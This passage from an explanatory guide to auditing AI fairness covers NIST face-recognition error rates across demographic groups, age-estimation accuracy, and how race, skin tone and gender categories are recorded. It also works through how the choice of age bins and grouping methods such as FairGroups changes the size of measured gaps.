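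False matches, by contrast, occur even between two excellent portraits. If an algorithm was trained on few photos of elderly West African women, it may distinguish poorly between their faces, and sharper images won't fix that. NIST's 50 cells use only high-quality portraits, so poor photography can't explain the gaps in the tables above.

Photography can still affect false matches. Grother showed that very low-resolution images, such as 32 by 24 pixels, can produce high scores for two different people, and that turning the head raises both kinds of error. NIST has not established whether poor images generally widen or narrow the gaps between groups, and says the answer depends on the algorithm.

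NIST's table is less detailed for false non-matches. It gives the best and worst rates on medium-quality border photographs by region of birth, but not by sex or age. A reader can't use it to find out whether a system rejects elderly West African women more often than young ones.

### Small rates and large searches

The Security Industry Association, a trade group, objected to the coverage of the 2019 study. Its *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that an algorithm can be highly accurate even if its error rates differ between groups, and that a rate 100 times the baseline sounds alarming only because the baseline is so small. Privacy SOS, a civil liberties website, called the same differences "significant, not minor". The industry judges algorithms by their absolute error rates, while its critics compare the rates between groups as a ratio.

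Grother and colleagues found that some highly accurate search algorithms had "undetectable" differences in false positives, a result that defenders of the technology can cite. It doesn't cover the single comparisons in the 50-cell table, where a leading algorithm can wrongly match 1 in 48 pairs of elderly West African women, a rate of about 2%, which is not low in absolute terms.

NIST has its own answer to the question of why anyone should care about rates this small. A search makes many comparisons, and each one is a chance to go wrong. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that someone who is not on a list of N people still matches somebody on it is

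1 − (1 − FMR)^N,

which is close to N × FMR when that product is small. Grother gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of one in a million. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match. With 10,000 visitors a day, the casino gets about five false alarms daily.

The ratio between groups' false match rates then determines which groups those visitors come from. In another NIST example, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men. If 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the database are searched against it, about 200 of the women and 8 of the men will match someone. Women therefore account for 96% of the false matches, although they make up only a fifth of the database.

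Real searches show similar gaps for some algorithms. NIST searched a database of about 350,000 people and found that one algorithm's false alarm rate for East Asian women was about 200 times its rate for East European women. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than 3 times the rate for East European women. Part of such a gap arises because groups with more entries in the database have more chances of a false match, and this database held about 94,000 East Asian women but only 11,000 West African women. NIST corrects for group size by dividing each group's false alarm rate by its number of entries. After the correction, one algorithm's rate for West African women was still about 60 times the rate for East European women and 125 times the rate for East European men. For another algorithm, the rate for West African women was only about 4 times the rate for East European women.

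The multiplication doesn't hold for every product. Some search algorithms adjust their scores to the database or avoid comparing every entry, and their false alarm rate stays roughly constant as the database grows. Police investigators often use no threshold and instead ask for a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50. Every search for someone outside the database then returns wrong people, whatever the searched person's group, and the outcome depends on how well the human reviewer does.

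Neither side's measure is enough alone. A hundredfold ratio between false match rates of one in a billion and one in ten million would not matter to someone unlocking a phone, but a twofold ratio between 1 in 100 and 1 in 50 would matter a great deal in a shop that scans every customer. Paravision argues for judging an algorithm by its false match rate in the group where that rate is highest, which suits its own product but is also the better starting point for an audit. Multiplying that rate by the number of comparisons a system will make within the group gives a rough count of the false matches to expect there. This approach also rules out an algorithm whose error rates are equal across groups but high in all of them.

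NIST similarly recommends setting the threshold for whichever group has the most false matches. This causes more false non-matches for everyone, which is probably acceptable for a watchlist at a stadium, because nearly everyone the system scans is a bystander. The US Federal Trade Commission reported that the system used by the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had generated thousands of false matches, and banned the company from using facial surveillance for five years.

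### Estimating age from a face

NIST also tests software that estimates a person's age from one photograph, which shops and websites want for age checks. The usual measure is mean absolute error, the average number of years between the estimate and the true age. An algorithm that estimates 22 and 28 for two people aged 25 has a mean absolute error of 3 years.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) tested six age-estimation algorithms on about 11 million photographs. On a set of visa photographs that NIST had also used in 2014, the lowest error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years. Accuracy depended strongly on the algorithm, image quality, sex, region of birth and age, and on interactions between them. No algorithm was best for every group. Image quality alone visibly affected accuracy. For people aged 18 to 24, one algorithm from the company Cognitec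 had an error of 2.5 years on immigration application photographs and 3.1 years on border photographs.

By April 2025 the test had grown to 22 algorithms. Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, broke down the errors on good-quality photographs by sex and by six regions of birth. The smallest error was 1.8 years, for East European men, and the largest was 3.3 years, for East African women. Errors were larger for women than for men. These figures are averages over ages 14 to 30, the range that matters for selling alcohol, so they don't show how well the software estimates a 70-year-old woman's age.

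Mean absolute error is also the wrong measure for an age check. Under a "Challenge 25" rule, a shop asks for identification from anyone the software judges to be under 25. A false positive is an underage customer the software judges to be 25 or older, which for a 17-year-old requires an overestimate of at least eight years.

NIST reports false positive rates at the challenge age as well as mean absolute error, because two algorithms with the same mean error can pass different shares of underage people. For example, one algorithm might overestimate the age of every 17-year-old by 3 years, while another is exactly right for 70% of them and 10 years too high for the other 30%. Both have a mean absolute error of 3 years, but at a challenge age of 25 the first would pass none of the 17-year-olds and the second would pass 30%. NIST also reports false negatives, which are people old enough to pass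 whose estimated age is too low.

Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the newest algorithms in the May 2026 update had smaller errors and smaller gaps between groups. Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate at Challenge 25, at 1.7%, with a stated margin of plus or minus one percentage point. Innovatrics brought its mean absolute error for East African men and women below 3.5 years, the level at which NIST colours a result yellow. Its earlier error must have been above that level, so the 3.3 years in Hanaoka's breakdown can't have been the upper limit for every algorithm.

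Although average errors are larger for women, in the May results Entrust's Onfido algorithm wrongly judged 12.8% of men too young, compared with 6.0% of women. These were respectively the second-lowest and lowest false negative rates that NIST had recorded, so even with one of the best algorithms on this measure, men would have to show identification unnecessarily about twice as often as women.

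## Choosing categories for race, skin tone and gender

Before measuring error rates, an auditor has to decide which attributes to record, how many values each can take, and who or what assigns those values. People can describe themselves, or an annotator, an instrument or another model can classify them from a photograph. These choices limit what the audit can find, because nobody can calculate an error rate for a group the data doesn't record.

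### How fine the categories should be

Broad categories hide differences between the people in them, and narrow ones leave too few people in each subgroup. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, tested this trade-off on "Asian Pacific Islander". This American category dates from the late 1960s and covers Hmong, Japanese, Cambodian and Indian Americans as well as Pacific Islanders.

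They used 2018 census data from California to predict income and, as a separate task, whether a person's commute took more than 20 minutes. They trained an ordinary model and five fairness algorithms with three versions of the race labels. The first version had a single Asian Pacific Islander group, the second separated Asians from Pacific Islanders, and the third had more than ten groups. They evaluated every model on the finest groups, regardless of its training labels, and measured the largest gap in true positive rate between any two of those groups.

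Training on the finest labels did not always give the smallest gap. On travel time, the algorithm of Kearns and colleagues, trained with two groups, gave the smallest gap, 3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may learn the quirks of a few individuals when groups are small, or that some groups are similar enough to benefit from pooling.

That result is about training. For evaluation, they recommend using the finest categories available, showing error bars for small groups, and reporting results for the larger group alongside. An auditor should therefore collect detailed categories even if the developer trained on coarse ones, since categories can be merged later but not split.

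### Race or skin tone

Race is the natural choice when the concern is discrimination, because laws refer to it and people treat each other according to it. But racial categories differ between countries and change over time, so "Black" or "Asian" in one country's data may mean something different in another's. Skin tone is more directly relevant to photography because it affects how much light reaches the camera. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that several researchers therefore prefer it for testing image software.

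Race and skin tone cannot replace each other, because an auditor who records only one could miss the better explanation for a difference in error rates. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier studies of face matching. In one, African Americans had more false matches than white Americans, and skin tone did not explain the difference. In the other, African Americans had more false non-matches, and low skin reflectance explained this better than race did, though not on every camera.

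### Three measures of skin tone

**The Fitzpatrick scale** sorts skin into six types by how it reacts to the sun, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick introduced it in 1975 to choose doses of ultraviolet light for treating white patients. It had four types until 1988, when he added two for darker skin.

Howard and colleagues asked 345 Black and white volunteers the standard sunburn question and measured the lightness of their cheeks with a colorimeter, a handheld device that records skin colour under its own light. Fitzpatrick type explained 48% of the variation in lightness, while race explained 72%. Using Fitzpatrick type instead of race may therefore give an auditor a less accurate measure of skin colour. Howard and colleagues also object that a type chosen from a photograph isn't a Fitzpatrick type, because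 nobody asked the person about sunburn. The *Gender Shades* labels are therefore better read as judgements of how dark a face looks.

**The Monk scale**, by the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten colour samples from light to dark, and the annotator picks the closest. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,747 people's ratings of their own skin with colorimeter readings. The group's full range of skin lightness spanned fewer than three steps on the Fitzpatrick scale and more than five on the Monk scale, so the Monk scale separates people better. The paper's own ten-tone scale, built from 2,517 skin measurements, was even more sensitive.

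**The individual typology angle** is a calculation from the colour of skin pixels or from an instrument reading. It uses a colour space called CIELAB, in which L is lightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white), a runs from green to red, and b runs from blue to yellow. The formula is

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180/π.

Lighter skin has a larger angle. *True to Tone?* (2026) gives the standard cut-offs, which many studies treat as equivalent to the Fitzpatrick types.

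| Typology angle | Usual name | Fitzpatrick type assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Above 55° | Very light | I |
| 41° to 55° | Light | II |
| 28° to 41° | Intermediate | III |
| 10° to 28° | Tan | IV |
| −30° to 10° | Brown | V |
| Below −30° | Dark | VI |

For example, skin with L = 65 and b = 15 has an angle of 45°, which falls in the "light" category. If a dimmer photograph lowers L to 55 and leaves b unchanged, the angle falls to about 18° and the same person is classified as "tan", two categories darker.

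### How far annotators agree

Annotators usually agree on skin tone to within about one step of a scale, but often disagree on the exact step. In *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer, 2021), three people assigned Fitzpatrick types to nearly 2,000 police photographs of African-American men. All three chose the same type for 36% of one batch and 31% of the other. Showing them example faces did not help. Correcting the colours in the photographs helped slightly, and every pair of raters then agreed to within one type on at least 89% of images. On the Monk scale, *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) found exact agreement on 38.8% of a validation sample and agreement within one tone on 88%.

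*Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) is a Google study with Monk as a co-author. Trained annotators in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines rated the skin tone of 19 people from photographs. Within each country, consistency was between 0.86 and 0.94 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The median rating across all five countries was within one tone of Monk's own rating for 18 of the 19 people.

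Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025), in *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, got a much worse result with three annotators and 90 hospital patients. Their consistency figure for the Monk scale was 0.64 (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.85). One likely reason is that the annotators saw only cropped patches of forehead and cheek, and *Skin Deep* (2023) suggests that people agree less when they can't see a face. Another likely reason is that two annotators agreed fairly well with each other but the third agreed with neither, which lowers the figure a lot when there are only three.

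More annotators would help with that problem. Schumann and colleagues recommend ten ratings for a difficult image, two from each of five regions, because annotators in different regions use the scale differently. In a smaller test, professional photographers in India mostly rated one person's skin tone from 3 to 5, while those in the United States rated the same person from 5 to 7.

Annotators' skin tone labels partly reflect the subject's race, and averaging can't remove this bias because the annotators share it. In a second experiment, Cook and colleagues showed photographs of eight people to 1,523 raters. On both ten-tone scales, raters of every race placed white subjects about two steps lighter than Black subjects with the same measured lightness. Only two pairs of subjects closely matched in lightness, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the 1,747 people who rated themselves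 showed the same bias, with white people choosing tones more than one step lighter than Black people whose skin measured the same.

### What cameras and lighting do

Calculating skin tone from pixels avoids annotators' biases, but the result depends heavily on the photograph. Howard and colleagues measured facial lightness in photographs taken in one laboratory under constant lighting, with different cameras and on different days. The measured lightness of one person's face varied by 38 or 39 units on average, three times the 13-unit difference between the average Black and white volunteers.

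Photographs from outside a laboratory are at least as hard to use. Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2026), in *Limitations of ITA for Skin Type Estimation Under Uncontrolled Imaging Conditions*, calculated the typology angle for 920 patches of healthy skin from medical photographs. The standard cut-offs matched the dermatologists' Fitzpatrick labels 22.9% of the time, while always guessing the most common type would have matched 51.3% of the time. Fitzpatrick type is about sunburn, so perfect agreement was unlikely, but a measure less accurate than a constant guess is no use for sorting people into those types. *CAMEO* (2026), a study of skin diagnosis software, abandoned its typology-angle groups after finding that many "dark" images were dark because of shadows, hair or the skin lesion itself.

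The method works much better when the auditor controls the camera. Howard and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between lightness in the photograph and the colorimeter reading when they used one camera and a correction based on a neutral grey background, compared with 0.45 for the mixed photographs. An auditor who can photograph people can get a good measurement this way, but for images from the web, a large and varied group of annotators is probably better.

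### Splitting by hue as well as lightness

The typology angle leaves out a, the green-to-red component, so it can't fully distinguish reddish from yellowish skin. *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) adds the hue angle, arctan(b / a), where a larger angle means yellower skin. The hue angle could matter for audits that include age, because the paper cites research in which both Asian and white skin darkened with age, but Asian skin became yellower and white skin became redder.

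In one test, the face-matching model ArcFace compared 1,000 pairs of photographs. Its accuracy differed by 1.1 percentage points between light and dark skin, and by 0.3 between red and yellow skin. Grouping by both gave a wider range, from 92.6% for dark-red skin to 96.8% for dark-yellow. But these percentages imply only 12 errors in 161 dark-red pairs and 4 in 124 dark-yellow pairs, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Another model, Dlib, was least accurate on dark-yellow skin.

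Their other tests are more convincing. In 22,500 pairings of faces, Twitter's image-cropping algorithm favoured red skin over yellow as well as light over dark. They also used an image generator to make the skin in 30,000 celebrity photographs redder. Microsoft's smile detector then classified more unsmiling people as smiling, and its accuracy on unsmiling people fell from 80.8% to 69.8%. The generator may have changed other details too, but an audit that recorded only lightness could not have found this effect.

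### People who don't fit the categories

Many datasets offer two genders and one race per person, so nonbinary and multiracial people have to choose a label that doesn't apply to them or tick "Other". Researchers often then exclude them from the analysis. Cook and colleagues removed 102 of their 1,857 volunteers, who had chosen "Other" as their race or hadn't specified their gender as female or male, because there were too few of them to analyse. That is defensible for a statistical model, but auditors should at least report the size of each such group and state that it is too small to judge.

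Wang and colleagues compared three ways to handle people whose race is "Other" during training: keep them as a separate group, reassign each to the group of the most similar person, or leave them out. Keeping them separate was often best for predicting employment, but for income, reassigning them worked better with two of the algorithms. People who choose "Other" can also have a shared identity. In the 2000 US census, 97% of them also identified as Hispanic.

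An auditor can't settle the question by accuracy, because leaving people out hides the errors made on them, and moving them to another category overrides what they said about themselves. Wang and colleagues warn particularly against assigning a nonbinary person to another gender. It seems better to let people choose several races and store every answer. The auditor can then count a woman who is Black and Asian in a multiracial cell and also in the totals for Black people and for Asian people. The auditor should point out that those totals will add up to more than the number of people in the test.

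Asking people is the best way to assign their gender and race, but it is often too late to ask once a dataset has been collected. Xiang and colleagues compared their FHIBE benchmark with 27 other image datasets of people, most of which came from the web. Consent was reported for only four of the 27.

### Merging categories without looking at the errors

Even careful categories will leave some cells too small. An auditor who decides what to merge after seeing the results can make a problem disappear. Suppose a model gets 10 of 40 people wrong in one group (25%) and 18 of 360 in a neighbouring one (5%). The merged group has an error rate of 7%. The auditor can prevent this by fixing a rule before running the model:

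1. Set a minimum number of people for each category, and a minimum number of true "yes" and true "no" cases. In their experiment on Asian and Pacific Islander groups, Wang and colleagues required 300 people and 30 of each outcome, though the right number depends on how much uncertainty the auditor can accept.
2. Set the permitted merges. A skin tone can merge only with the tone next to it, and an ancestry group only into the broader category that the census or the law already uses.
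3. Start with the smallest category and merge until everything reaches the minimum, looking only at the counts. If a category has no permitted merge, report it separately as too small.
4. Use the same merged categories for every model, and publish the original counts.

For example, suppose the minimum is 300 people and Monk tones 8, 9 and 10 have 400, 150 and 60. Tone 10 merges with tone 9 to make 210, which is still too few, so the pair merges with tone 8 to make 610.

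*Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues, 2025) does the opposite and forms skin tone groups that differ as much as possible in the disparity. This is suitable for finding problems but not for deciding which groups to merge.

American regulators already group skin tones in advance. In January 2025, the FDA proposed new tests for pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. It wants manufacturers to assess participants' skin tone with both the Monk scale and the typology angle. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA is proposing at least 150 participants, spread over three skin tone groups.

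### What wrong labels do to a gap

Random labelling mistakes make groups' error rates look more similar than they are. Suppose two equally large groups have error rates of 20% and 10%, and an annotator mislabels a random 10% of each group as the other. The measured error rates are then 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 10% = 19% for the first group and 11% for the second, so a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 8. If the annotator mislabels a share e of each group, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. An auditor who knows e from a sample with reliable labels can divide the observed gap by 1 − 2e to recover the true gap.

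Mislabeling distorts measured error rates much more for small subgroups. Suppose one group has 50 people and an error rate of 30%, another has 950 people and a rate of 10%, and 10% of each group is again mislabeled as the other. Five people leave the small group and 95 enter it, so most of the people now in it are mislabeled. Its measured error rate falls to about 16%, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 20 points to about 6.

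These calculations assume that labelling mistakes are unrelated to the model's mistakes, which often isn't true of photographs. A badly lit face may get too dark a label and also be harder to recognise, which would exaggerate the gap between dark and light skin. Using another model to assign labels carries a similar risk. An auditor who inferred gender with one of the classifiers that misclassified most generated images of Black women as men could label many Black women as men, and so remove them from the subgroup that needs checking.

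Bad labels can also lead an auditor to link errors to the wrong attribute. Howard and colleagues simulated face-matching scores that depended on skin lightness, gender and age, but not on race, then repeatedly fitted statistical models to find out which attributes mattered. When lightness came from colorimeter readings, 97.2% of the fitted models included lightness and 16.5% included race. When it came from the mixed photographs, only 29.2% included lightness and 99.6% included race. Race was recorded accurately and correlated with lightness, so it served as a proxy for lightness when lightness was measured poorly. An auditor who finds that race predicts errors better than skin tone should therefore check how well each was measured before drawing a conclusion.

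### Whether a table can capture intersectionality

Some scholars object that sorting the experiences Crenshaw described into fixed categories makes everyone in a category look alike. Wang and colleagues accept that numbers have this effect, and say it will always limit quantitative studies.

An auditor still needs a table, even though the objection is right about what it leaves out. Without counts for each combination, a company can answer any complaint by pointing to its good average. The audit report can also include interviews with people the system failed, and explain who chose the categories and whom they exclude. Crenshaw's own account of the General Motors case combined the layoff figures with the hiring history behind them.

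## Dividing age into bins

Most datasets record age as a number of years, so an auditor who wants age groups has to divide it into bins, which are intervals such as 40 to 49 that count as one category. Skin tone scales come with ready-made steps, but age has no standard set of bins, and the choice of bins can change the size of a reported gap severalfold. *Fair Enough?* (2023), a paper on the limits of fairness requirements, gives an example from US credit law, which forbids lenders to discriminate by age. Someone auditing a lending model still has to decide whether to compare every year of age or a few broad classes, such as under 30, 30 to 60 and over 60.

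### How the cut changes the gap

Suppose an auditor tests a model on 10,000 adults and gets these invented results.

| Age | People | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 3,000 | 90 | 3% |
| 30–39 | 3,000 | 90 | 3% |
| 40–49 | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |
| 50–59 | 1,200 | 72 | 6% |
| 60–69 | 600 | 72 | 12% |
| 70 and over | 200 | 48 | 24% |

The error rate is flat until age 50 and then doubles with each age band. If the auditor compares only two groups, younger and older people, the size of the gap depends on where "older" starts.

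| Cut at | People in the older group | Error rate, younger | Error rate, older | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4,000 | 3.0% | 6.3% | 3.3 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 3.0% | 9.6% | 6.6 |
| 60 | 800 | 3.4% | 15.0% | 11.6 |
| 70 | 200 | 3.9% | 24.0% | 20.1 |

The model and the people are the same in every row, but depending on the age cut, a developer who wanted to look good could truthfully report a gap of 3.3 points and a critic one of 20.1. Cutting at 40 gives a small gap because half of the people aged 40 and over are in their forties, and the model does as well on them as on anyone younger.

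But narrow bins can leave too few people to measure error rates reliably. The band with the worst error rate has only 200 people. If the auditor crosses it with five racial groups and two sexes, each of the ten cells gets about 20 people, and a single error changes a cell's rate by 5 percentage points. Even if the true error rate is 24% in every cell, about one cell will show 10% or less by chance, and about one will show 40% or more. An auditor who took those figures at face value would report a gap of at least 30 percentage points between two groups with the same true error rate.

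### False gaps inside a wide bin

Merging the two oldest bands into "60 and over" gives a group of 800 people, but it can also create a racial gap in error rates where none exists at any given age. A larger sample won't remove this gap. Suppose the 800 people belong to two racial groups, A and B, and the error rate depends only on age.

| | Aged 60–69 | Aged 70 and over | All aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
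| Group A | 54 of 450 (12%) | 12 of 50 (24%) | 66 of 500 (13.2%) |
| Group B | 18 of 150 (12%) | 36 of 150 (24%) | 54 of 300 (18.0%) |

In group A, 90% of people are in their sixties, while group B is split evenly between the two bands. In the merged bin, group B's error rate is 4.8 percentage points higher than group A's, even though the model is equally accurate for people of the same age in both groups.

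A wide bin can hide a real gap in the same way. Suppose the model gets worse for group A, with an error rate of 16% in the sixties and 28% from 70. Group A's error rate is now 4 points higher than group B's at every age, but its rate in the merged bin is 17.2%, still below group B's 18%.

An auditor can check for this by reweighting both groups to the same mix of ages. In the original example, three quarters of the 800 people are in their sixties. Weighting each group's error rates by the overall age mix gives both groups a rate of 0.75 × 12% + 0.25 × 24% = 15%, and the false gap disappears. The check depends on the error rates in the narrower bands, so it is unreliable when those bands are nearly empty. It also can't correct for age differences within a band. For example, the "70 and over" band could contain 72-year-olds from one group and 88-year-olds from another.

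The top age bin is often open-ended. The oldest group in NIST's face matching table is everyone over 65, so part of the difference between two regions in that group could arise because the people photographed in one region are older. This probably explains little of the large gaps NIST reports, but it could easily explain a small gap.

### Ways to set the boundaries

**Legal ages** suit an audit meant to show whether a company complies with a law. US employment law, for example, protects workers aged 40 and over, so a lawyer will want to see a cut at 40. But legislators choose these ages for reasons unrelated to a model's errors, so there is no reason to expect the error rate to change at the same point, and in the example it does not change at 40.

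**Ages where the task changes** often make better boundaries. For software that checks the age of people buying alcohol, the legal minimum and the challenge age of 25 matter more than round numbers. For a model that predicts income, the ages at which people leave education and retire are the obvious candidates. Choosing these boundaries takes some knowledge of the subject, and experts may disagree.

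**Equal widths**, such as ten-year bands, are easy to understand, and an auditor can reuse them across models and datasets. But the number of people in each band can be very uneven. In the example, the youngest band has 3,000 people and the oldest has 200.

**Equal counts** solve that problem by putting the same number of people in each bin, so the bins' error rates are about equally precise. Cutting the 10,000 people into quarters gives 2,500 in each. The oldest quarter contains everyone over 50 and the oldest 500 people in their forties. Its error rate is 8.3%, against 3% in the youngest quarter, so the reported gap is 5.3 points. About two thirds of the oldest quarter are under 60, and the 24% error rate for people over 70 no longer appears in the results. The boundaries also depend on the sample, so the oldest quarter of a university's applicants and the oldest quarter of a hospital's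 patients cover very different ages.

**Boundaries chosen from the data** are based on the model's results. An auditor or an algorithm tries many cuts and keeps the ones that separate the groups most clearly. This can reveal a pattern nobody thought to look for, but it overstates the gap between groups unless the auditor measures that gap on different people.

*Fair Enough?* contrasts quantiles, which put equal numbers of people in each bin, with bins based on common-sense knowledge of how society divides people by age, but doesn't recommend one over the other. For most audits, ten-year bands are probably the best default, with an extra boundary at any age that matters legally or for the task.

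Some researchers object to bins altogether. *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (2025) cites a survey that lists treating age as a category among the causes of age bias in AI. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) keeps age continuous to avoid "arbitrary quantization", although its method assumes that performance only rises or only falls with age. Auditors who analyze age without bins will often still need them to summarize the results, because regulators and the public ask about groups.

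### The bins that datasets and tests use

*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) reports that a large share of fairness research uses the same three datasets: Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. Adult has US census records for predicting income, COMPAS has records of criminal defendants with scores from a tool that predicts reoffending, and German Credit has records of 1,000 loan applicants. When researchers copy the age bins along with the data, one person's choice of bins can affect dozens of papers.

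*Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) divides the ages in the Adult dataset into six groups meant to match career stages. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) divides those in COMPAS into three. *Priority-based Post-Processing Bias Mitigation for Individual and Group Fairness* (2021), which studies electricity tariffs, uses only two groups, "young" and "old".

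| Dataset, test or law | What it concerns | Age bins |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Loans | Usually two, cut at 25 |
| COMPAS | Predicted reoffending | Under 25; 25–45; over 45 |
| Adult, in the 2026 study | Income | Six between 17 and 80, starting with 17–25 and 26–35 |
| Electricity tariff study | Household prices | 45 and under; over 45 |
| NIST face matching | False match rates | Five, including 12–20, 20–35 and over 65 |
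| FHIBE | Images of people | Five between 18 and 75 |
| US age discrimination law | Employment | Protection from 40 |

A 42-year-old is classed as "old" in German Credit, in the middle group in COMPAS and as "young" in the tariff study, and is protected as an older worker under US employment law. Two papers that both report a gap "by age" may therefore be comparing different groups of people.

**German Credit** is the clearest example of an age cut that limits what researchers can find. The data records applicants' ages as numbers, but *Fair Forests* (2017) notes that researchers usually convert them to two groups. The usual cut is at 25, so the older group includes everyone from people in their mid-twenties to pensioners. Comparing the two groups can reveal a problem for very young applicants, but almost nothing about how a model treats old ones. In the invented example, the available cut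 nearest to 25 is at 30. It gives error rates of 3.0% and 4.9%, a gap of only 1.9 points, although the model is wrong about nearly a quarter of the oldest people.

The dataset is also small. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of fairness methods, reports a gap of 12.2 ± 6.0 points in favourable decisions between German Credit's age groups. The gap in true positive rates, which is closer to a gap in errors, is 8.3 ± 6.1 points. With spreads this large, a researcher would struggle to show that one fairness method beats another.

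Fair Forests avoids depending on the cut during training. It trains decision trees to avoid separating people by a protected attribute, and compares protecting age as two groups with protecting it as a number. Protecting the number made a single tree fairer at the usual threshold, and the paper argues that it also protects against unfairness at every other threshold. For random forests, which combine many trees, the two versions did about equally well. These results are about decisions rather than errors, but they suggest that a developer who has exact ages gains little by discarding them.

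Fairness software encourages the habit of using only two groups. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), a paper describing an IBM toolkit, defines a protected attribute as one that splits a population into groups, and a privileged value as one that marks a group with a historical advantage. These definitions work tolerably well for race in many countries, but age is more awkward because the middle-aged can have the advantage over both the young and the old.

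An audit of COMPAS across three age groups found that the tool treated the 4,109 people aged 25 to 45 roughly fairly by the audit's measures. The 1,529 people under 25 had a higher false positive rate than older people. The 1,576 people over 45 had even larger disparities, in both true and false positive rates. The paper concludes that COMPAS treats older people more unfairly than young ones, but the size of a disparity alone doesn't show this, because a group can also differ when the tool wrongly flags fewer of its members.

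A single cut can completely miss a pattern in which error is high for the young and the old but low in between. Suppose the error rate is 12% for 1,000 young people, 4% for 2,000 middle-aged people and 12% for 1,000 old people. A cut through the middle of the middle-aged group puts 160 errors among 2,000 people on each side, so both sides have an error rate of 8% and the gap between them is zero.

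### How FairGroups chooses boundaries

FairGroups is the algorithm that Shilova and colleagues used to group skin tones by disparity. It also works on other continuous attributes, including age.

The user chooses the number of groups, K. For each group, FairGroups calculates how far the group's rate of some outcome is from the rate for everyone. It squares that difference, weights it by the group's share of the population, and adds up the results:

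score = Σ P(group k) × [P(Y = 1 | group k) − P(Y = 1)]²

This is the variance between the groups, and FairGroups searches for the boundaries that maximise it. In the paper, Y = 1 means a favourable outcome, but an auditor interested in errors could let it mean that the model was wrong.

With two groups, the score simplifies to π(1 − π) × gap², where π is one group's share of the population. The gap² factor favours a boundary near the most extreme group, while π(1 − π) favours equal halves. For the errors in the age example, the formula gives the following scores, in squared percentage points.

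| Cut at | Gap | π(1 − π) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.3 | 0.24 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 6.6 | 0.16 | 7.0 |
| 60 | 11.6 | 0.0736 | 9.9 |
| 70 | 20.1 | 0.0196 | 7.9 |

FairGroups would cut at 60. The gap is much larger at 70, but a cut there scores lower because so few people are over 70. This weighting suits a description of the whole population better than it suits an auditor looking for the worst-case error, who may care most about a small group. If the user asks for three groups instead, the best boundaries are 60 and 70, which give the oldest people their own bin.

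To find the best boundaries, FairGroups first divides the attribute into a fine grid. It counts the people and outcomes in each interval, then uses running totals to calculate the rate for every possible stretch of neighbouring intervals. It then tries every combination of K − 1 boundaries and keeps the one with the highest score. For ages 18 to 90 in single years, there are 72 possible boundaries and about a million ways to choose four of them. A computer can check them all because the rates are already stored. The result is the best possible for that grid, although a finer grid might have a better solution.

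The paper also tests k-means clustering, a faster alternative that groups intervals with similar rates. If the rate only rises or only falls along the attribute, each group is an unbroken range. If the rate is high at both ends, k-means can group the young with the old and put the middle-aged in a separate group, so the groups aren't usable as age bins.

Shilova and colleagues first tried FairGroups and k-means on synthetic data where they knew the correct bins. They generated 50,000 points with values from 0 to 100 and set the chance of a favourable outcome at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, changing it at 20, 30, 55 and 88. They scored each method with the Rand index, the share of all pairs of points that two groupings either both put together or both separate. When the values were spread evenly, FairGroups scored 0.99 and k-means 0.97. When the values clustered around the middle, FairGroups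 scored 0.97 and k-means 0.80.

This test is fairly easy because the true pattern had five sharp steps and the user set the number of groups, K, to five. With real ages, error probably changes gradually, and nobody knows the right K. The score can't determine it, because splitting a group never lowers the score and usually raises it. Shilova and colleagues leave the best choice of K to future work.

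Their main test used 84,602 photographs of women from CelebA, a celebrity face dataset, and a model trained to predict whether annotators had called a face "attractive". They chose this label for illustration and acknowledge that it is biased. The model predicted "attractive" less often for women with darker skin. With six groups, the FairGroups boundaries scored 0.092, k-means scored 0.089 and the standard skin tone cut-offs scored 0.078.

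The advantage was larger with two groups. The usual cut for skin lightness scored 0.045, while FairGroups scored 0.079. Under the usual cut, both groups looked close to average, so an auditor might have concluded that the model had no skin tone bias. With four groups based on lightness and hue, the usual boundaries revealed one disadvantaged group and FairGroups revealed two.

The skin tone scores are labeled as variances but are probably standard deviations. By the paper's own formula, a variance of 0.045 between two groups requires a gap of at least 42 percentage points, which is too large for the groups to be described as close to average. A standard deviation of 0.045 requires a gap of about 9 points. The methods rank the same either way, but the scores are unreliable for calculating the size of a gap.

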